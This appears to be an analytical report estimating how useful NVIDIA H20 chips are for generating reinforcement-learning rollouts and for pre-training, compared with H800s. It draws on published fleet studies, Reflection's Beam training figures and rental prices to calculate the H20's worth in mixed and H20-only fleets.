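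Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers barely changes how the chips compare if the model uses 8 bits for both storage and arithmetic. Each number takes half as long to read and both chips calculate twice as fast, so the batch sizes of 37, 44 and 295 stay the same. In the worked example, the long-context ceilings roughly double, to about 7,100 tokens per second for the H20s and 5,900 for the H100s. If a developer stores the weights in 8 bits but still calculates in 16, the H100 benefits more, because there is less to read but just as much to compute, and it overtakes the H20 at a batch size of about 22 instead of 44.

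Some systems also guess an extra token and check it together with the next one. This uses each cached number twice per step, which again favours the H100. In Meng and Pan's test of grouped-query attention, processing two tokens per step eliminated the H20-3e's 35% lead.

A developer with many H20s can choose a model design that suits them, or adapt an existing model. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1, without retraining it, so that it could use grouped-query attention. On eight H20-3e chips, it generated text 22% to 35% faster at equal batch sizes than the same converted model running in MLA's compressed form. Its average score on eight standard tests hardly changed (77.79% against 77.84%), but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05. The conversion therefore did damage that the test scores did not show, and a developer would probably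 have to train the model further before relying on it for RL.

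## How much of a training run is rollout generation?

How much an inference-strong chip can contribute to training depends on RL's share of all the compute that goes into a model and on generation's share of RL compute. People arguing about the H20 often merge the two. If RL takes half of the total compute and generation takes 80% of RL, generation accounts for 40% of the total. If RL takes only a tenth, the same 80% comes to 8%.

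### RL's share of training compute

Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that laboratories still spent little on RL compared with pre-training, although they expected RL to attract many billions of dollars. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero are consistent with this. The run produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If they were as long on average as the maths samples from the partly trained R1, about 6,100 tokens, the run generated some 32 billion tokens, whereas pre-training a large model takes trillions.

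A month later, xAI released Grok 4. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that xAI had spent equally on pre-training and RL, and called this an industry first. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported the company's claim that Grok 4's RL used ten times as much compute as Grok 3's. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI ran this RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, after improvements that made training six times as compute-efficient.

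If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had pre-training runs of the same size, the first two claims imply that RL was about a tenth of pre-training for Grok 3. That would agree with Patel and AJ. But the claims come from a product launch, and "equal" could refer to money, chip time or arithmetic operations, and these measures can give very different answers for RL.

Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger share but includes few numbers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the laboratories as intensely focused on scaling RL compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, says that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. The post concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at frontier laboratories generally, but one company that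 scaled up RL twentyfold on an existing base model is weak evidence for that.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is more cautious. It calls the data on RL scaling thin and argues that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models. Estimates based on those models may therefore be a poor guide to how much RL a developer needs now.

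### The Beam figures

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, published the numbers needed for a proper comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion per token. Reflection pre-trained it for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, NVIDIA chips much newer than the H100. It then ran RL for about four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, mostly on reasoning, programming and other agentic tasks. Counting one chip running for one day as a GPU-day:

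Pre-training: 6,144 × 21.9 ≈ 135,000 GPU-days

RL: 10,500 × 28 = 294,000 GPU-days

On these figures, RL took 2.2 times as much chip time as pre-training. The pre-training figure of 135,000 GPU-days includes 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, and without them it falls to about 124,000. The RL figure is an upper limit because it assumes that Reflection ran at peak capacity for all 28 days. The company says only that its configured capacity reached 1,920 chips for weight updates and 8,576 for generation, and it resized the weight-update group several times. But RL would have matched the 135,000 GPU-days with an average of 4,800 chips, less than half the peak.

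The calculation leaves out a "midtraining" stage between pre-training and RL, which taught Beam to handle longer texts and took about 94 hours, according to Reflection. It also leaves out the training of a second version of the model for safety and conversational behaviour, and the merging of the two versions by having a third learn from both. Merging required its own rollouts, which is why Reflection's rollout totals differ slightly. In one place it gives over 100 million for the main RL run, but elsewhere it gives 80 million for the production jobs and reaches 100 million only by adding preparatory runs and the merging stage. Even 80 million is 15 times as many as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

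Chip time doesn't show how much arithmetic the chips did. Pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradients. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens therefore required

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Reflection's own measurements imply a similar result, about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips averaged 18% of their peak speed during training steps, and 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model.

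The number of operations in Beam's RL run depends on how much of the chips' peak speed it used. In its own estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL, which is lower because generating text leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Applied to 294,000 GPU-days on chips with a peak of 2,250 teraFLOPS, the RL range gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 0.9 to 3.4 times the pre-training figure. Beam's RL could have used slightly less arithmetic than its pre-training while occupying more than twice as much chip time.

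Other developers may divide their compute differently, particularly those with much larger pre-training runs. Reflection reports that Beam's scores kept improving as it added RL compute, with no sign of a plateau. If other developers see the same result, they have a reason to increase RL's share too.

### Generation's share of RL

During Beam's RL, Reflection assigned between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generation for each chip that computed weight updates. Generation therefore had between 80% (3.9 / 4.9) and 84% (5.4 / 6.4) of these chips.

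Gao and colleagues found a much lower share when they profiled RL on SWE-bench, a collection of software faults for a model to repair. They trained Qwen3-8B on 32 H800s and timed five steps in which nothing failed. The steps averaged 366 seconds. Generation took 54% of that time, weight updates 23%, starting the environments 15%, and various overheads the rest. To start an environment, the system fetches a software image and launches an isolated container for the model to work in.

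The two results differ less than they appear to, because the 80–84% figure excludes environments and overheads. If we count only generation and weight updates in the SWE-bench profile, generation's share is 54 / (54 + 23) = 70%.

Differences in definition also explain part of the spread in a wider set of measurements. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at universities and Huawei, cites earlier studies in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of a step. The highest figure came from tasks with long outputs. In the researchers' own tests, rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. These figures cover the whole rollout phase, which in agentic tasks includes waiting for tools and environments. By this definition, Gao and colleagues'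 figure rises from 54% to at least 69%.

### Why chips, time and arithmetic give different shares

If the same chips first generate rollouts and then compute the weight update, generation's share of elapsed time is also its share of chip time. The rollout shares in the survey all come from synchronous training, in which the weight update waits for the rollouts to finish. Reflection's system is asynchronous, with generation and weight updates running at the same time on separate chips. Both take 100% of the elapsed time, so only the number of chips assigned to each shows how the developer divided its resources.

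The ratio of generation time to update time converts roughly into a ratio of chips. In Gao and colleagues' profile, generation took 2.3 times as long as weight updates. If a developer split the two jobs between separate groups of H800s running at the same efficiency, it would need about 2.3 generating chips per updating chip to keep both groups busy. Reflection used about twice that ratio, for a much larger model and a different mix of tasks.

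Both measures include chips that are doing little. Jacob and colleagues studied systems that wait for every rollout before updating the weights. When the model wrote database queries over several turns, up to 30% of chip time was idle, mostly because chips that had finished were waiting for others to complete long rollouts. Small batches wasted up to another 9.8%. Gao and colleagues reserved four of their 32 H800s for a second model that judged the results. Those four averaged 7.4% utilisation, so an eighth of the chips did less than 1% of the work that the full set could have done.

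The arithmetic gives a much lower share for generation. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so generation accounts for

2 / (2 + 6) = 25%

of the operations if the trainer uses each token once. The share rises if the system generates rollouts that it doesn't learn from. If the trainer skipped the 55% of problems on which every attempt succeeded in Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, it would learn from only about 45% of the generated tokens, and generation's share of the arithmetic would be about 43%.

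If the trainer uses every token once, generation does 25% of the arithmetic but occupies 80–84% of Beam's chips, so each generating chip would do only a twelfth to a sixteenth as much useful arithmetic as each updating chip. Reflection likewise reports that decoding with a large mixture-of-experts model leaves most of a chip's compute idle.

### Prefill and waiting in agentic tasks

Agentic tasks can require a lot of prefill even when the system keeps the KV cache between turns. More than 94% of the input tokens in Beam's RL were already in the cache, yet new input tokens outnumbered generated ones for much of the run.

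Reflection's tests of the finished model show how this can happen. The tests replayed recorded coding sessions in which each request contained 80,000 to 100,000 input tokens, about 95% of them cached. The chip must process the remaining tokens, about 4,000 to 5,000, before it can generate any output.

RL also requires computation that ordinary use of a model doesn't. When new weights arrive during a rollout, the cached data for the earlier text no longer matches them. Reflection let the model finish its current turn with the old cache, then reprocessed the entire history with the new weights at the next turn. A long rollout could go through several such updates.

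The token counts don't measure prefill time directly, because an input token usually takes less time to process than an output token takes to generate. But the H20 is slow at prefill, and Gao and colleagues found that the better chip for a task depended on the balance between prefill and decode. Generation's share of RL is therefore an upper limit on the share that suits an H20 well.

Agentic tasks also involve waiting, which a faster AI chip can't shorten. When environments failed in Gao and colleagues' profile, the average step rose from 366 to 513 seconds, and starting environments took up 78% of rollout time. Such failures occurred in about one in ten steps in Alibaba's production system. Even without failures, making all rollouts wait for the slowest environment at each turn lengthened the rollout phase by up to 21%. In the failure-free profile, a chip that generated text twice as fast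 would cut the average step from 366 to 267 seconds, a saving of only 27%.

A well-designed asynchronous system can fill much of the waiting time by working on other rollouts. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one weight update in five included a rollout that had taken over six hours. Reflection kept as many as 110,000 rollouts in progress at once and updated the weights without waiting for the slow ones. Delayed rollouts still took up memory, because the system kept a rollout's cache available where possible while a tool was running.

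### How far "rollouts dominate training" holds

Multiplying the two shares gives the share of Beam's combined pre-training and RL that went to generation. The result depends on how much of its maximum RL fleet Reflection used on average, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Average use of the RL fleet | RL (GPU-days) | RL's share of chip time | Generation's share of chip time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
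| 100% | 294,000 | 69% | 55–58% |
| 75% | 220,500 | 62% | 49–52% |
| 50% | 147,000 | 52% | 42–44% |

Generation was thus probably the largest single use of chip time in making Beam, and may have taken more than half of it. Its share of the arithmetic was lower, at about 12–33% even if the RL fleet was in full use. This range combines Epoch AI's utilisation range with the estimate that generation makes up 25–43% of RL arithmetic.

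The claim that rollouts dominate RL is well supported for chip time. They took the largest share in every measurement above, from about half to over 90%, though some of that time went on prefill and waiting. The claim that they dominate training as a whole rests mainly on Beam, with weaker support from what xAI and Cursor have reportedly said, and was probably false for most developers in mid-2025. A laboratory that still spends ten times as much chip time on pre-training as on RL would spend less than 8% of the combined total on generation, even with Beam's division of chips.

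## What happened when rollouts were run on H20s?

Two research groups have published detailed comparisons of H20s and H800s in RL. In both, H20s generated rollouts more cheaply than H800s when most of the work was decoding, although each H20 was slower. H20s performed poorly at weight updates, and the best fleet for a given budget combined the two chips.

### Three fleets for the same money

In *AREAL-HEX*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the fastest fleet they could rent on a fixed budget. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the Chinese payments company Ant Group, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on maths problems. They priced an H800 at $5.28 an hour and an H20 at $1.85, so one H800 cost as much as 2.85 H20s. Their first test compared 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 H800s and 24 H20s, each costing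 $163 to $171 an hour in total.

The mixed fleet trained every model faster than either single-type fleet. In the main experiments, it was on average 1.39 times as fast as H800s of equal cost and 2.62 times as fast as H20s. Its speed relative to the H800s ranged from 1.31 times for the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.50 times for the largest. The single-type fleets ran AReaL, the software that AREAL-HEX extends, in the best arrangement Yan and colleagues could find for each.

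The single-type fleets fell behind for different reasons. A large fraction of the H800s had to generate rollouts, which left much of their arithmetic capacity unused. In the H20 fleet, weight updates took up a large fraction of the chips and still slowed training. By the specifications Yan and colleagues used, five H20s should roughly match one H800 at updates. In practice five were not enough, partly because spreading the work over many more chips reduced efficiency.

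The study also gives the cost of each stage. The table shows the published figures, in thousandths of a dollar per token.

| Model size (parameters) | Generation on H800 | Generation on H20 | Weight updates on H800 | Weight updates on H20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 5.58 | 2.06 | 1.66 | 5.16 |
| 7 billion | 11.4 | 4.15 | 3.05 | 9.51 |
| 14 billion | 34.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 |

These costs can't be right in absolute terms. At 1.14 cents a token, an H800 would generate fewer than 500 tokens an hour with the 7-billion-parameter model, yet 24 H800s processed almost 6,000 tokens a second in the same study. The ratios between the chips' costs are more useful, because a mistake in the units would affect both chips equally. Generating a token cost about 2.72 times as much on an H800 as on an H20, while training on a token cost about 3.12 times as much on the H20. These ratios barely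 change with model size.

Yan and colleagues compared a fleet of 24 H800s, which cost $126.72 an hour, with a mixed fleet of 32 H800s and H20s, which cost $86.64 an hour. At their prices, the mixed fleet must have contained 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s. The mixed fleet cost 32% less, and its speed ranged from 3% lower to 6% higher, depending on the model.

### From cost per token to speed per chip

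A slow chip can be the cheaper one to use if its rent is low enough. Multiplying the H20's cost advantage by the ratio of the prices gives its speed relative to an H800:

Generation: 2.72 × (1.85 / 5.28) ≈ 0.95

Weight updates: (1 / 3.12) × (1.85 / 5.28) ≈ 0.11

An H20 generated rollouts about 95% as fast as an H800 but ran training updates only 11% as fast, so it would take nine H20s to replace one H800 in the trainer. Since an H20 rented for 35% of the price of an H800, it was the cheaper choice for any job it could do at more than 35% of the H800's speed.

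The fleet comparison suggests a lower figure for generation: if 24 H20s replace 16 H800s, each H20 is worth 16 / 24 = 0.67 of an H800. This figure includes the time the mixed fleet lost moving weights between the two types of chip, which a comparison of generation alone leaves out.

The 0.95 ratio may also overstate how well the H20 compares with the H800, because Yan and colleagues list the slower version of the H800, with 756 teraFLOPS and 2 TB/s. If their H800s were limited by memory bandwidth for most of generation, using the 3.35 TB/s version would reduce the H20's ratio to as little as 0.95 × 2 / 3.35 = 0.57. If they had the faster version and listed the wrong specifications, the ratio needs no correction.

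Either way, the result is below the theoretical maximum for work limited only by memory bandwidth, where the H20 should be faster chip for chip. The models were small, which left plenty of memory for large batches, so the H20's arithmetic speed was probably the limit part of the time.

### Tasks that suit the H20 and tasks that don't

StreamRL, a 2025 system, also separates generation from weight updates, and its generators send samples to the trainer incrementally. Gao and colleagues group it with systems that would run all generation on cheap, high-bandwidth chips such as the H20 and all updates on chips such as the H800. They found this division too simple for agentic tasks.

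The experiment compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same to rent, running Qwen3-8B with a maximum context of 32,000 tokens. One task, GEM-Math, takes fewer than five turns with long reasoning, so it is mostly decode. The other, FrozenLake, is a game of 20 to 100 turns and is mostly prefill.

On GEM-Math, the H20s needed between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time, depending on the batch size. On FrozenLake the H800s were faster and needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time. Dividing by the number of chips gives the speed of one H20 relative to one H800:

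GEM-Math: (2 / 6) / 0.79 ≈ 0.42, up to (2 / 6) / 0.49 ≈ 0.68

FrozenLake: (2 / 6) × 0.53 ≈ 0.18

The FrozenLake figure is the H20's worst result, and the chip did better at some other batch sizes. The next table puts both studies on the same scale, setting the H800 to 1 in each column and using a price ratio of 2.85.

| Work | Study | H20 output per chip | H20 output per dollar |
|---|---|---:|---:|
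| Generating maths rollouts | Yan and colleagues | 0.95 | 2.72 |
| Weight updates | Yan and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Decode-heavy rollouts | Gao and colleagues | 0.42–0.68 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Prefill-heavy rollouts | Gao and colleagues | 0.18 at worst | 0.50 at worst |

The two studies differ on how fast an H20 generates rollouts, although they share two authors at HKUST. Gao and colleagues list their H800s' memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB/s. The adjusted figure of 0.57 for Yan and colleagues' test falls within Gao and colleagues' range, so the version of the H800 could explain the whole difference. Differences in tasks and software could also explain it. One H20 did not generate rollouts faster than one H800 in either study.

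Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger fleets and a mixture of tasks. They kept 32 H800s for weight updates and tried three rollout fleets of roughly equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, or 64 H800s with 24 H20s. The 208 H20s had more than three times the total memory bandwidth of the 72 H800s but were the slowest of the three fleets. On these tasks, each H20 must have done less than 72 / 208 = 0.35 of the work of an H800 on average. Below about that fraction, an H20 is no longer cheaper than an H800 for the same work.

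The mixed fleet was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone. The maths and short game tasks ran on the H20s, and the prefill-heavy tasks ran on the H800s. Replacing 8 H800s with 24 H20s raised total memory bandwidth by 29% and lowered total arithmetic speed by 6%. The best speedups over the H800s alone were larger than the extra bandwidth would provide, so separating the two types of task may also have helped.

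A single rollout can also be split, with H800s doing the prefill and H20s the decode. Gao and colleagues tried this on software-engineering tasks with four servers of eight chips each. For Qwen3-32B, rollouts finished only 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast as when the same chips did both phases. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, the speedup was 1.11 times with one H800 server and three H20 servers, and 1.21 times with two of each. Both models performed worst with three H800 servers and one H20 server, because one server could not keep up with the decode.

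### Keeping both types of chip busy

In a mixed fleet, neither type of chip should have to wait long for the other. Gao and colleagues' software works as follows:

1. Generating chips produce rollouts continuously and place the scored ones in a buffer.
2. When the buffer holds enough for a batch, the trainer takes them. The generators stop accepting new requests but keep their unfinished rollouts.
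3. The generators load the latest weights and rebuild the KV caches of the unfinished rollouts.
4. They resume writing while the trainer computes the next update from the batch it took.

The system discards any rollout that began more than α versions ago. Raising α from 1 to values up to 6 shortened the average step by a factor of at most 1.22, because fewer rollouts were discarded. But even at α = 2, the model took slightly longer to reach its target score, which explains the preference for a limit of one version.

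This limit makes slow chips harder to use, because the system discards any rollout that takes too long. Adding H20s increases the number of rollouts in progress, but each rollout finishes no sooner unless the operator also runs fewer of them on each chip.

Rebuilding the caches is prefill work, which the H20 does slowly. Consider Qwen3-32B on eight H20s whose memory is full of rollouts averaging 32,768 tokens. That is 81 rollouts, or about 2.65 million tokens, and at two operations per parameter for each token the rebuild takes at least

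2.65 million × 64 billion / (8 × 148 trillion) ≈ 143 seconds

Eight H800s could process the same tokens in about 21 seconds. A developer can avoid the rebuild by letting each generator finish its current rollouts with the old weights, but then a few long rollouts can delay the switch to the new weights.

Yan and colleagues built a scheduler that decides which chips train the model and which generate rollouts. It starts with one division of the fleet, finds the best way to run each stage on its share of the chips, and estimates how long each stage takes. It then moves arithmetic capacity from one stage to the other until the two times are nearly equal. Chips with fast connections tend to go to the trainer and chips with high memory bandwidth to the generators. The scheduler rules out plans in which updates take longer than generation, because rollouts would then reach the age limit and the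 generators would have to stop. It took two minutes to find a plan for 56 chips.

Weight transfer is the main drawback of the split. Yan and colleagues' H20 and H800 machines exchanged data at 1.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 5 between machines of the same type. Both stages paused during the transfer, which for the 14-billion-parameter model took 113 seconds in the mixed fleet and 26 seconds among H800s. On average, transfers took up 13.5% of training time in the mixed fleet and 1.9% in the H800 fleet. The speed-ups above already account for this lost time.

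Better software can hide most of the delay. Gao and colleagues had the trainer write new weights to a store in ordinary computer memory, and the generators fetched them from there while rollouts continued. For Qwen3-32B, this reduced the pause from 157 seconds to under 10. Gholipour and colleagues list another system, AReaL-DTE, which made transfers between clusters 19.9 times as fast by taking advantage of the fact that fewer than 2% of the weights change in a step.

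A frontier model would take longer to send over the link. Sending one copy of a model with Beam's 501 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take at least 334 seconds at 1.5 gigabytes per second. It would take at least 20 seconds over the 200-gigabit Ethernet connection in Gao and colleagues' tests. A developer with H20s and H800s in different buildings would therefore need a reasonably fast connection between them.

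### A production run on 3,000 chips

Gao and colleagues also describe a week-long run at Alibaba on more than 3,000 GPUs. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, the company's coding product. The mathematics and software engineering tasks averaged between 1 and 48 turns, with responses of up to 46,000 tokens.

Five chips generated rollouts for each one that computed weight updates, so generation had 83% of the chips, about the same share as in Beam's training. Rollouts were still the bottleneck. The training chips sat idle for up to 62% of an iteration, waiting for enough rollouts, and the longest iteration lasted an hour and a half. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating the wait would have shortened training by at most 22%. More cheap chips for generation could have saved some of that time if they handled the mix of prefill and decode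 well.

Gao and colleagues don't name the chips used in this run, so it doesn't prove that H20s can generate rollouts for a very large model. They mention that they didn't need to adjust the assignments of task types to hardware during the week. This suggests that the cluster contained more than one type of chip, since such assignments have no effect in a uniform cluster, but it doesn't show whether any were H20s, or how many. The measurements known to include H20s only go up to models of 32 billion parameters and fleets of a few hundred chips.

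### Chinese chips in the rollout fleet

In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), Li, Nie and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and StepFun generated rollouts on H800s and two Chinese chips, Huawei's A910X and Iluvatar's BI-V150. They updated weights only on H800s and used no H20s.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory size (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price per hour |
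|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 | 0.80 | $0.22 |
| A910X | 313 | 64 | 1.94 | $0.67 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | $2.00 |

Both Chinese chips have much less memory bandwidth than an H20. But at these prices, the BI-V150 offers 2.2 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H800, and the A910X offers 1.7 times as much.

The CadenceRL system moves rollouts between chips as the work progresses. When a chip starts to run out of memory, the system removes its longest rollout and fills the space with shorter ones, which keeps the batch large. The long rollouts move to chips with more room, which hold fewer at a time, so each rollout advances faster. Once the age limit prevents new rollouts from starting, the system gathers the remaining long ones on the chips best suited to them, usually H800s, and frees the other chips to begin again with new weights.

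In mixed fleets running Qwen3-8B, CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best competing software. It also cut the time within which 95% of rollouts finished by up to 64%. The fleet with only Chinese chips produced the most tokens per dollar. However, Li and colleagues gave the trainer spare capacity so that it never limited the result, so they measured generation alone, not the speed of a complete training system.

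This affects what H20s are worth in two ways. Software can use chips with very different speeds, so a developer doesn't need a uniform supply of any one product. The H20 also has domestic competitors for rollouts that it would not have for weight updates, which stayed on H800s in the best configuration of each system.

### How far the prices can be trusted

Both H20 studies take their rental prices from the same earlier paper, MegaScale-Infer, so their agreement on cost is not independent evidence. Export rules were also already distorting those prices by restricting new H800s but not H20s. The limited stock of H800s probably made them more expensive to rent, and so made the H20 look better per dollar.

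The comparison depends heavily on rental prices. Li and colleagues price an H800 at $2.00. If an H20 still cost $1.85, it would have to run at no less than 93% of an H800's speed to be the cheaper choice. Of the estimates above, only Yan and colleagues' 0.95 is high enough, and only just. The rent of an H20 may well have fallen too, in which case it would regain part of its advantage. Speed per chip is a more durable measure than output per dollar because it doesn't change with the market.

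But a Chinese developer may be unable to buy more H800s at any price. In that case, if it already has enough H800s for weight updates, even an H20 that works at half the speed of an H800 lets it generate more rollouts.

### From faster training to better models

Yan and colleagues measured the number of tokens processed per second, averaged over 30 training steps, and reported no accuracy scores. A faster system doesn't necessarily produce a better model sooner, because the model may learn less from older rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient and found that only 12 came with measured gains in both computing speed and learning. They recommend measuring how many chip-hours a system needs to reach a given level of quality.

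Gao and colleagues came closer to that standard. They trained Qwen3-32B on 96 H800s and 32 H20s until it reached an average validation score of 0.85, and compared this with AReaL on 128 H800s. The mixed fleet completed steps 1.31 times as fast, and its chips cost about 17% less per hour. The two systems also handled old rollouts differently, so the gain can't all be attributed to the H20s, but it is similar to the gain from mixing chips in the equal-cost test.

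Li and colleagues found that average rewards rose almost identically under six ways of scheduling rollouts, but they tracked Qwen3-8B for only 30 iterations. We can't tell from either result how a mixed fleet would perform over the thousands of steps in a run like R1-Zero.

Using different chips for generation and training could also affect learning through small numerical differences. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the generator and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same text even with identical weights, because their software or numerical precision differs, and that this distorts the update. The risk should be modest with H20s and H800s, which belong to the same NVIDIA generation and can run the same software. It may be greater when Huawei or Iluvatar chips generate the rollouts and NVIDIA chips run the training.

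The per-chip ratios may also change for larger models, because a mixture-of-experts design favours the H20 and DeepSeek's compressed attention favours the H800. A developer of such a model would have to measure its own rollouts before deciding how many H20s could replace an H800.

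## Can permitted chips produce a frontier model?

On H20s alone, a developer could probably pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in two months, but a run fifty times the size of DeepSeek's largest in 2026 would take years. The H20 is about twice as useful for RL to a developer that also owns some H800s, because the H800s can compute the weight updates. A developer with only H20s has to use most of them for those updates, which are the work they do worst.

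### A developer with only H20s

Suppose a fleet of H800s completes an RL run and spends a share *g* of its chip time on generation and the rest on weight updates. An H20 generates rollouts at *a* times the speed of an H800 and computes updates at *b* times its speed. Each hour of H800 time then becomes *g*/*a* hours of generation and (1 − *g*)/*b* hours of updates on an H20. The worth of one H20, measured in H800s, is

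*V* = 1 / (*g*/*a* + (1 − *g*)/*b*)

Take *g* = 0.8, about the share in Beam's training, and *b* = 0.11, from Yan and colleagues' costs. For rollouts that are mostly decode, *a* = 0.7 is near the middle of the range from 0.42 to 0.95 that the two H20 studies found:

*V* = 1 / (0.8/0.7 + 0.2/0.11) = 1 / (1.14 + 1.82) ≈ 0.34

The developer needs about three H20s for each H800 it lacks. Weight updates occupy 20% of an H800 fleet but 61% of the H20 fleet. If the rollouts are mostly prefill and *a* falls to 0.18, its lowest measured value, *V* is about 0.16 and the developer needs six H20s per H800.

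| Generation's share (*g*) | H20's speed at generation (*a*) | H20's speed at updates (*b*) | Worth of an H20 (*V*) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The last row assumes that the H20 generates text 20% faster than the H100, as its critics claimed. Even then, *V* rises only from 0.34 to 0.40. If generation took no time, *V* would still be no more than 0.11 / 0.2 = 0.55. For this developer, the H20's disputed generation speed matters less than its slowness at everything else.

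The formula assumes that the developer can divide its chips in the right proportion, and that a large fleet is as efficient per chip as a small one. The second assumption is doubtful. Yan and colleagues found that generation took about 3.5 times as much chip time per token as weight updates on H800s. If the trainer uses each generated token once, *g* is about 0.78, and with their *a* of 0.95 the formula gives each H20 a worth of 0.35 H800s. But in their equal-cost tests, the H20 fleet ran at about 53% of the H800 fleet's speed with about 2.75 times as many chips, so each H20 was worth about 0.19 H800s. Much of the difference probably comes from spreading the updates over so many slow chips. A figure of 0.34 for an all-H20 fleet is therefore optimistic.

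The developer can raise *g* by generating more attempts per problem and learning only from the most informative ones, which moves work from updates to generation. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so raising *g* this way increases the H20's calculated value more than it improves the model.

### A developer with some H800s

If the developer also has H800s, it can assign every H20 to rollouts, where each is worth *a*. In a fleet of 1,000 H800s with *g* = 0.8, 800 initially generate rollouts and 200 compute updates. The developer then adds H20s that generate at 0.7 times an H800's speed and moves H800s from generation to updates so that neither stage waits for the other.

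| H20s added | H800s generating | H800s updating | RL speed (in H800s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 660 | 340 | 1,700 |
| 3,000 | 380 | 620 | 3,100 |
| 5,700 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,800 |

In the first four rows, the H20s only generate, which frees H800s to compute updates and makes updates five times as fast. At about 5,700 H20s, no H800 is left generating. Beyond that, some of the new H20s have to compute updates, and each new H20 adds only 0.34, the same as in an all-H20 fleet.

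In general, substitution lasts until the developer has

*g* / ((1 − *g*)*a*)

The limit is 5.7 H20s for every H800 in this example and 22 if *a* = 0.18. But when *a* is that low, an H20 adds only 0.18 before the limit and 0.16 after it, so owning H800s hardly changes an H20's value.

H20s and H800s do more work together than separately. On their own, 5,700 H20s would do the work of about 1,900 H800s. Adding 1,000 H800s raises the total to the equivalent of 5,000 H800s, so each added chip contributes as much as three would in a fleet of only H800s. A modest stock of H800s bought before October 2023, or of smuggled chips, can therefore make a much larger purchase of H20s useful for training.

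H20s can also replace H800s in serving customers. A company that runs its chatbot on H800s can move it to H20s and use the H800s for pre-training. IFP cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, that inference accounted for 40% of the use of NVIDIA's chips in early 2024. That figure isn't specific to China, but if it holds for a Chinese developer with 5,000 H800s, about 2,900 H20s could take over the chatbot and free 2,000 H800s. This would increase the training fleet by two-thirds. Using the same H20s directly for pre-training would add the equivalent of only about 310 to 430 H800s.

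Tencent has at least designed for this use of the chip. In its documentation for *Hy3 preview*, a model with 295 billion parameters, the company recommends the H20-3e or another chip with large memory for running the model on eight GPUs. Customer requests also arrive in small batches more often than rollouts do, which favours the H20.

An H800 freed from serving customers is not always as useful as one bought for training. Pre-training needs many chips on one fast network, and a company may have spread its serving chips across several data centres. The freed chips could still generate rollouts or run small experiments. If the company has already moved its service to H20s, more H20s would let it serve more customers but would not free any more H800s.

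### Pre-training on H20s

Both developers need a pre-trained model before RL can begin. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper about testing AI research assistants, puts the full training at 2.788 million H800-hours. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so this comes to about 57 days. (IFP gives four months in one passage and less than two in another. The shorter figure is consistent with the hours.)

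The H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, and in Yan and colleagues' tests it reached 11% at weight updates, the part of RL that most resembles pre-training. Dividing by those two ratios gives

2.788 million / 0.15 ≈ 19 million H20-hours

2.788 million / 0.11 ≈ 25 million H20-hours

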